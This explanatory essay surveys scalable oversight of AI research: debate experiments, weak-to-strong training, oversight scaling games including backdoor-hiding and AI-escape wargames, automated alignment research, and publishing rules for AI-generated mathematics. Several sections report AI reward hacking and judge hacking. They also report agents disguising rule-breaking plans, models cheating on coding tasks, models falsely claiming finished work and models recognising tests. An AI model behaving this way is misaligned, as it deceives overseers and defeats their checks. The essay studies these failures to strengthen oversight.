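Theorists have partly solved the problem of how much work an honest debater must do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the original debate scheme assumed an honest debater could simulate an exponential number of steps. For a problem of size 50, that could mean 2⁵⁰ steps, about a million billion. In their new protocols, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number, such as 50³, or 125,000, even against an opponent that uses exponentially many. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites later work on the conditions under which debate stays reliable despite obfuscated arguments. Nobody has established how often real scientific arguments meet those conditions.

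### People as the weaker judges

To test an oversight method, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. Ajeya Cotra suggested in 2021 using models whose abilities lie between those of laypeople and experts. In these "sandwiching" experiments, laypeople try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts then grade the results.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early sandwiching experiment by Bowman's group, in which non-experts answered two sets of hard questions after talking with an imperfect model. They did better than either they or the model had done alone, according to *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024). They must therefore have rejected at least some of the model's mistakes. But no sandwiching experiment can test work that is beyond every expert,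 because nobody could grade it.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy is closer to ordinary use, since a user typically reviews a single model's answer. It also reports that when people misjudged a consultant's answer, the consultant had often obscured the relevant evidence.

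The early debate results depended on whether the debaters could see evidence that the judge couldn't. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates failed to help judges in 2022. Debate did better than consultancy in 2023, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In a 2024 study in which debaters had no such advantage, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone. The 2024 result matters most for superhuman science, where a referee may have all the data and code and still not follow the argument.

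Carro and colleagues then tested debate on science. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair in three turns of at most 100 words. Across five experiments, 507 people judged the results, and the researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic.

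| What people saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, followed by a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Both gains from debate were statistically significant, but each question had only two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. The percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Debate helped many people abandon a false belief, but 42% of the group still chose the false statement afterwards.

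Carro and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered. Accuracy on those questions rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the test gave no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

Weaker AI models gained less consistently from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though chance could explain the fall. When several copies of one model discussed a question, the only copy with the right answer abandoned it more often than the only copy with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, which is one more reason to use checkers whose errors differ.

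### Weaker models as judges and teachers

A judge's task is harder when its verdicts train the model it is judging. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tracked this kind of training on competition-style mathematics problems. They rewarded a Gemini model whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its solution, and used the correct answers only to measure progress.

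With no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy eventually fell. It learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, a failure known as reward hacking. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution and earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge could then tell right solutions from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

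| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| The weaker judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 2.1 points of a 4.7-point gap, or about 45%. The stability matters more than those two points because, in a field with no known answers to check against, nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

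The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, though a limit can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle fault. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces judge hacking unless designers restrict the players. They could spot the hacking because they knew which solutions were correct. In a field without known answers, a critic that won every argument might have seemed excellent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds that AI critics have helped people find flaws in summaries and code but sometimes invent problems.

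In weak-to-strong training, a strong model, the student, learns from the answers of a weaker model, the teacher. Researchers test whether the student outperforms the teacher and score the result by the share of the performance gap it recovers. For example, the gap is 20 percentage points if the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student would get 80% after training on correct answers. A student that gets 70% after training on the teacher's answers has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. A student can outperform its teacher because it already has much of the necessary knowledge and mainly needs to learn what the task is. But it can also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes.

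Newer experiments use a weak model's criticism instead of its answers. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a model with 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on following instructions from 61.6 to 68.7. The stronger model also improved on difficult science questions. But both models are small, and people already knew the answers to all the questions.

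### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how an overseer's chances of success change as the AI being overseen becomes more capable. Language models played four games in which one side tried to catch or stop the other. The researchers measured the models' general ability using Elo ratings from a website where people compare models' answers. People would be expected to prefer the answer of a model rated 400 points higher about ten times in eleven.

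They then estimated how well nested oversight would work. In this scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Small steps are easier than one large one, but every step has to succeed. If five steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. The table gives the estimated chance of success at a 400-point gap, with the best number of steps for each game.

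| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the one secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after reading both arguments | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is close to having no oversight at all, because a judge who picked a side at random would succeed 50% of the time. The other games have far lower success rates, but random play would almost never win them.

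The trends behind these numbers are more favourable to debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from extra ability than inspectors did, because stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, though these were no harder to detect.

The models date from early 2025 or before and were following instructions to deceive, so the percentages are a poor guide to how today's systems would perform in a real laboratory. An overseer's estimated chances generally fell as the gap widened, even when the steps were as favourable as possible, and this finding is more likely to last.

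Companies don't appear to rely on these methods yet. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it is too early to say which method would work best for AI agents in everyday use.

### When the research is about making AI safe

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, and AI agents have begun to do some of it. People have to check this work as they would any other science, but a mistake here could lead a company to trust an unsafe system.

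In an early attempt, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model under a weak teacher. Two people spent seven days on the problem and recovered 23% of the performance gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The 97% score was real, but it came from small models, and the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* goes on to report that the results vanished in production.

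A broader study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), followed in August. It gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known AI faults to reduce, such as deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and shared their scores.

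The agents tried 1,601 methods, too many for people to rerun. Chen and colleagues instead decided in advance what would count as success and built the checks into the process:

- The agents never saw the test questions, and one test for each fault stayed hidden from them entirely.
- Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any result.
- An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Bastounis's team later found that kind of mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.
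- Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities on three standard tests scored nothing.

For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that people can accept a large volume of AI research without reading it all, if they have sound tests that the AI can't see.

The comparison with human researchers is weaker evidence. Twenty-eight people with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven faults the people worked on. On average, the agents took 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. But the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and don't treat the comparison as a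 direct contest.

They also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten had built training data that imitated the tests, and eight had tried to disguise a plan that broke the rules (some did more than one of these). None of the reported methods came from these 39 attempts. The monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, though, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that the model could recognise in copies of itself. Some agents had stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

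One smaller test came closer to the situation that scalable oversight is meant for. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 brought that version to 65% in simulated conversations that probe for bad behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so the result can't show what would happen if the gap in capability were large.

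### Where the comparison with science breaks down

Training can adapt a model to whoever examines it, whereas a protein folds the same way whether or not a referee is looking for mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that a model that learns from human approval therefore drops the mistakes people catch and keeps the ones they miss.

Suppose a model's papers contain 100 obvious errors and ten subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 91 of the 110, or 83%. If training then removes errors at those same rates, ten obvious and nine subtle ones remain, and reviewers catch only about 52% of those. Training has helped, because fewer errors get past the reviewers, but anyone who still believed that review catches 83% of errors would trust the approved papers too much.

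Models already exploit weak checks in some settings. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Freivalds' test resists this kind of exploitation because the machine can't predict the questions. Hidden tests like those in the August study use the same idea, but with a weaker guarantee. A model may recognise that it is being tested, and in their larger experiments Chen and colleagues rejected training methods that made this more likely.

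Scientists also have time to correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", and gave the idea up only after experiments and a new theory undermined it. Mathematicians relied for two decades on a classification theorem with a gap in its proof. Neither mistake did lasting damage. But a company that wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe may release it before anyone finds the error, and Bowkis and colleagues fear the harm could then be catastrophic.

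How much this matters depends on what a system can do. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misbehaviour in current models is often easy to catch, so companies can still learn from their mistakes much as scientists do. Their argument applies to systems that could cause irreversible harm, for which the methods of checking would have to work the first time.

Many of the judgements involved in overseeing superhuman AI cannot be settled by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts disagree about what counts as a good answer. Nobody can safely give a powerful system the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers test weaker models or artificial situations and then judge how much the results mean. A debate can break that judgement into smaller questions, but some of these will also require judgement.

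Combining the evidence is another such task. Suppose a company thinks a new model is equally likely to be harmless or to be secretly pursuing aims of its own. AI agents then produce ten papers, each of which doubles the odds that the model is harmless. If the papers are independent, those odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance that the model is dangerous drops below 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false, and they provide no evidence if it is. The chance that the model is dangerous is then about 5%, some 50 times higher, even though every paper reported its own results correctly.

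Science has a version of this problem whenever a field shares a method, and later experiments usually expose it. For AI safety, Bowkis and colleagues want researchers to practise on cases with known answers. In one proposed exercise, one team uses AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest having AI agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check closely. Another agent would score these studies by how well it could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have much less to read, but if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the condensed studies could repeat it and still get a perfect score.

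## Rules and institutions that keep people able to check

Hidden tests, random audits and debates all need people to run them, and those people need training and a reason to do the work, which rules and institutions can provide. Human checking fails when there are too many results, when they are too hard to follow, or when the check depends on whoever produced them. Most safeguards address only one of these problems.

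### Rules for releasing results

Mathematicians have written the most detailed rules so far. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, philosophers, historians and others met at Leiden University to discuss machines in mathematics. A working group then spent eight months on the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed. It criticizes companies for announcing results before anyone can examine them. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three hard competition problems, but did not publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

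The declaration asks authors to disclose their tools and take full responsibility for correctness and citations. It asks professional bodies to insist on peer-reviewed publication. For automated results, it suggests extra requirements, such as a human description of the main argument, formal verification where appropriate, or outside review before submission. These requirements would make difficult results easier to follow, but they would also slow the flow of papers, because authors would have to do work they now leave to readers.

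The rule about responsibility is hard to apply to a proof that no person understands. In August OpenAI expressed respect for the declaration's signers and took responsibility for the correctness of its ten proofs, but wrote that claiming human authorship for them would be a misrepresentation. A company can usefully promise to correct errors, but it can't answer a reader's question about a step that none of its staff can follow.

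The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) tried to write rules for this case. OpenAI had approached some mathematicians about an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent group of nine, including Gowers and Witten. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated results and received over 600 replies. It published its advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, on 29 September 2026. AGMAI wants a mathematician who fully understands a result to publish it in the usual way and give talks about it. It also lists what the company should provide for results that nobody understands yet.

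OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares the main requests with what the company did, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did in October | Followed? |
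|---|---|---|
| Don't test advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use | Used an unreleased model, which it says it is working to release | No |
| Name the model | Described it only as an internal frontier model | No |
| Publish the prompts | Withheld them | No |
| Summarise the model's reasoning for each result | Gave summaries for 10 of 372 families | Barely |
| Give the time and computing cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly |
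| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Supplied Lean code for fewer than half of the main results and promised more | Partly |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave the total it attempted, about 4,000, but no list of failures | Partly |
| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Promised to improve both in future releases | Poorly |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls and that records changes | Used its own GitHub repository and kept earlier versions public | Partly |
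| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Promised |

A week was a short time to respond, which may excuse some of the bad writing. It doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the model's name and the prompts, which would have been the easiest items to supply. According to Engadget, OpenAI told *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent.

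OpenAI gave the total of 4,000, an improvement on August, when it didn't say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success (Willison, 2026). Readers still can't calculate the number of failures by subtracting the published results from the total, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times.

Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) argues that mathematicians should demand the prompts and model names behind AI-generated proofs, as experimental scientists expect a description of the apparatus. These details don't help anyone follow a proof, but they would let others adopt the methods and make it easier to settle who was first. One reader objected that nobody asks a human mathematician to make her inspiration reproducible. That objection is fair if the only question is whether the theorem is true. But someone who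 knows which model wrote a proof can choose a checker from a different company. And if that model turns out to make a particular mistake often, readers know which papers to re-examine.

The request to stop using private models is the most demanding. AGMAI fears a two-tier system in which companies outrun the rest of the field, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI argues that it has to evaluate its internal models on mathematics to develop tools for scientists, and Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's models had already saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. A company could instead test a model on lemmas that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, as First Proof does. That wouldn't leave hundreds of new papers for others to read. But finding enough of these lemmas would be difficult, since a First Proof round has ten problems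 and OpenAI used about 4,000.

### Who could enforce the rules

AGMAI has no decision-making power at any company. Its members take no payment, and apart from confidentiality requirements, they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, according to Hairer (2026) in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*. That protects the group's independence, but a company can still gain credibility by consulting it, even if the company ignores much of the advice. The group stressed that taking part did not validate the October results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, but Engadget reported that the group had "confirmed" the breakthroughs.

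Some mathematicians favour a boycott. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) reportedly has 752 members, who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies. AHM (2026) accused OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central request and urged mathematicians to stop working with it. One commenter on Woit's blog doubted that even a boycott by every academic would hurt the companies much. Another thought the companies had more to lose, because customers may not buy a tool from a company that competes with them. Neither had evidence. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October complained that AI companies weren't keeping their promises to be more transparent.

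Rules have more force when the organisation that makes them controls something people want. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for a Millennium Prize only after it has been published for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI can't shorten that wait by announcing that it has a solution. Journals, conferences and funders have similar power over researchers, but less over a company that can publish on its own website.

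### Policies at journals and conferences

Most journals now have rules about AI, but authors rarely follow the ones on disclosure. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing*, He and Bu (2025) found that about 70% of more than 5,000 journals had a policy. They also examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, and only 76 disclosed any use of AI. Disclosure takes an author a few minutes and could reduce dependence by letting editors know which AI checkers to avoid, but only if many more authors do it.

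Conferences can enforce rules on referees more easily, because many referees also submit papers. ICML, a large machine-learning conference, assigned some of its 2026 referees to a policy that banned language models. The organisers hid instructions in the manuscript files that made a chatbot put telltale phrases into its review. They caught about 500 referees who had agreed to the ban and broken it, and rejected 497 papers connected with them. This is good evidence that a conference can punish careless cheating, but weaker evidence that the ban produced independent reviews, since a referee could avoid detection by removing the hidden text or describing the paper to a chatbot.

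Funders can directly limit how many applications they review. Since September 2025 the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one lead researcher, partly because AI had made it easy to submit dozens. A similar limit on papers would save referees' time, but journals would lose some good work, and the difficult papers that remained would be no easier to read.

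### Paying people to check

*What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* (Chetty, Saez and Sándor, 2014) reports an experiment with 1,500 referees at the *Journal of Public Economics*. Shortening the deadline from six weeks to four cut the median time for a report from 48 days to 36. Adding $100 for meeting the shorter deadline cut it to 28. The money had little or no effect on how many people agreed to review or on the quality of their reports. Small payments can therefore help with a backlog, but they don't make referees better at finding errors.

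Larger payments could fund people to understand and rewrite the whole October release. At the pace of Kogler and his colleague, this would take about 7,400 working days and cost about $3.7 million at $500 a day. Woit cites an estimate that OpenAI used more than $10 million of computing on the Navier–Stokes problem alone. By these rough figures, understanding the whole release would cost less than half as much as computing that one proof, though it would be harder to find enough specialists than to find the money.

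AGMAI wants AI companies to pay for such work and existing non-profit institutions to choose the projects. This would prevent a company from choosing who checks its results. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement who will decide how to spend the funding it promised.

In experimental science, the usual proposal is to reserve public money for replication. The Dutch research council set aside €3 million for this in 2016, and DARPA's Friend or Foe programme does something similar. With 1% of its budget, a funder that spends $1 billion a year could pay to replicate about 190 papers at the cancer project's average cost. That is only a small part of a growing literature. But replication is still among the best remedies for dependence, because an experiment can contradict a claim that every AI reviewer accepts.

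The Leiden Declaration also asks governments to invest in public computing, and asks mathematical organisations and non-profit funders to support research laboratories that are financially independent of industry. The US National Science Foundation has given researchers computing time through a pilot programme since January 2024. Swiss public institutions used a national supercomputer to train Apertus, a language model released in 2025 with public weights and training methods. Scientists who use such a model can let anyone rerun their work, though the model may be less capable than a private one.

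The main obstacle to rerunning most of OpenAI's results is access to the model, not the cost of computing. In August the company claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten problems. At that price, outsiders could rerun a random sample of 60 October problems for at most $120,000. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that until outsiders have the model, people should treat claims that a single agent solved a problem in one attempt as unverified. Those claims are about the model, so they can be false even if the proof is correct. With access, outsiders could also ask the model to prove statements they know to be false and count how often it produces a convincing proof, which would reveal more about its error rate than a collection of its successes.

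### Training and regular practice

Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard in October to discuss how their profession should adapt. Their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (Harvard CMSA, 2026) recommends keeping ways to contribute to mathematics without AI. It also recommends that all of a paper's authors understand it in detail, even if Lean or an AI system has checked it, unless the paper clearly divides their roles.

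The report also proposes changes to what young researchers gain from such work. It recommends that departments give credit for an independent proof even when AI has produced an overlapping one, which would help people in Kogler's position. It also recommends credit for turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. It suggests that applicants might leave future plans out of their research statements, presumably so that nobody can give their ideas to an AI system first. Departments could adopt much of this now, though the report acknowledges that it may mean more work for staff. The proposals are too recent for anyone to know whether they help.

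A doctoral programme could also include stages without AI. Students might have to find planted errors in papers on their own before they could referee with AI, then take another test without AI a year later. Testing students matters more than banning AI, because some forms of AI help, such as the hints in the Turkish trial, seem to do trainees little harm.

Researchers who have finished training also need practice working without AI, which is slower than working with it. If all 400 people in a field did this for half a day a week, it would take up a tenth of their working time, equivalent to 40 full-time researchers. A researcher who did it when her rivals didn't would probably publish less than them, so the habit is unlikely to last unless employers or funders require or reward it.

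Airlines have faced the same problem. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that flight data showed an increase in errors when pilots flew by hand, and it encouraged airlines to let pilots practise on ordinary flights when the workload was low. In 2016 a government inspector found that the FAA was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand. Longer FAA guidance in 2022 advised airlines to write policies on manual flying and give pilots opportunities for it. The 2013 and 2022 documents were only advice, but since 2019 US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to fly departures and arrivals manually and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

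Journals could copy the idea of practising when the stakes are low. A referee might read a routine paper unaided before opening the AI report, but use every available tool on a drug trial. The compulsory simulator sessions are a better model than the advice, because someone can confirm that they took place. Practice on a few familiar instrument failures didn't seem to help pilots in a study by Casner and colleagues, so scientists should probably practise on errors they haven't met before. It is hard to tell how much the FAA's guidance has improved safety, since aircraft and other training changed over the same years.

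A field could instead pay a small group of experts to keep the skill. The US nuclear weapons programme had no such group when it needed to make a classified material called Fogbank again in the 2000s. It had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Recovering the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. Engineers eventually discovered that the material had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers hadn't recognised.

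In a field of 400, a permanent group of 40 would take about as much working time as half a day a week from everyone. Its members would get far more practice, but with 40-year careers the group would take on only one new person a year, and people who had worked together for decades might share the same blind spots. Two-year terms would avoid this. The group would then need 20 new people a year, so a typical researcher would serve about twice in a career.

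### Results beyond any expert

Even experts who have kept their skills may not be able to check a superhuman result. The five physicists who examined OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof checked that its formal statement matched the problem, but they did not claim to fully understand the written proof. Paying more referees doesn't help if none of them can follow the argument, and clearer writing helps only up to a point.

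Formal proof remains useful because a reader only has to understand the theorem's statement and definitions. That still takes expertise, so a field with limited time for unaided practice should spend some of it on finding faulty theorem statements. In experimental science, a clinical trial can show that a drug works even if nobody can follow the reasoning that led an AI system to propose it, so funding for replication and computing remains useful. A complete list of failures is useful too. Statisticians can use it to estimate how often a system is right, even if they can't follow its arguments, as long as proofs or experiments eventually settle a sample of the cases.

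Some results, such as a claim that a powerful AI system will never turn against its users, can't be formalised or safely tested. The remaining safeguard is to limit how people use these results. Drug regulators already do this when they require trials on a few volunteers before trials on thousands. Moving in stages takes longer, and it works only if the early failures are small enough to survive. If the first failure could be catastrophic, somebody needs the authority to forbid the use until people have a check they trust. Neither AGMAI nor a journal has that authority.
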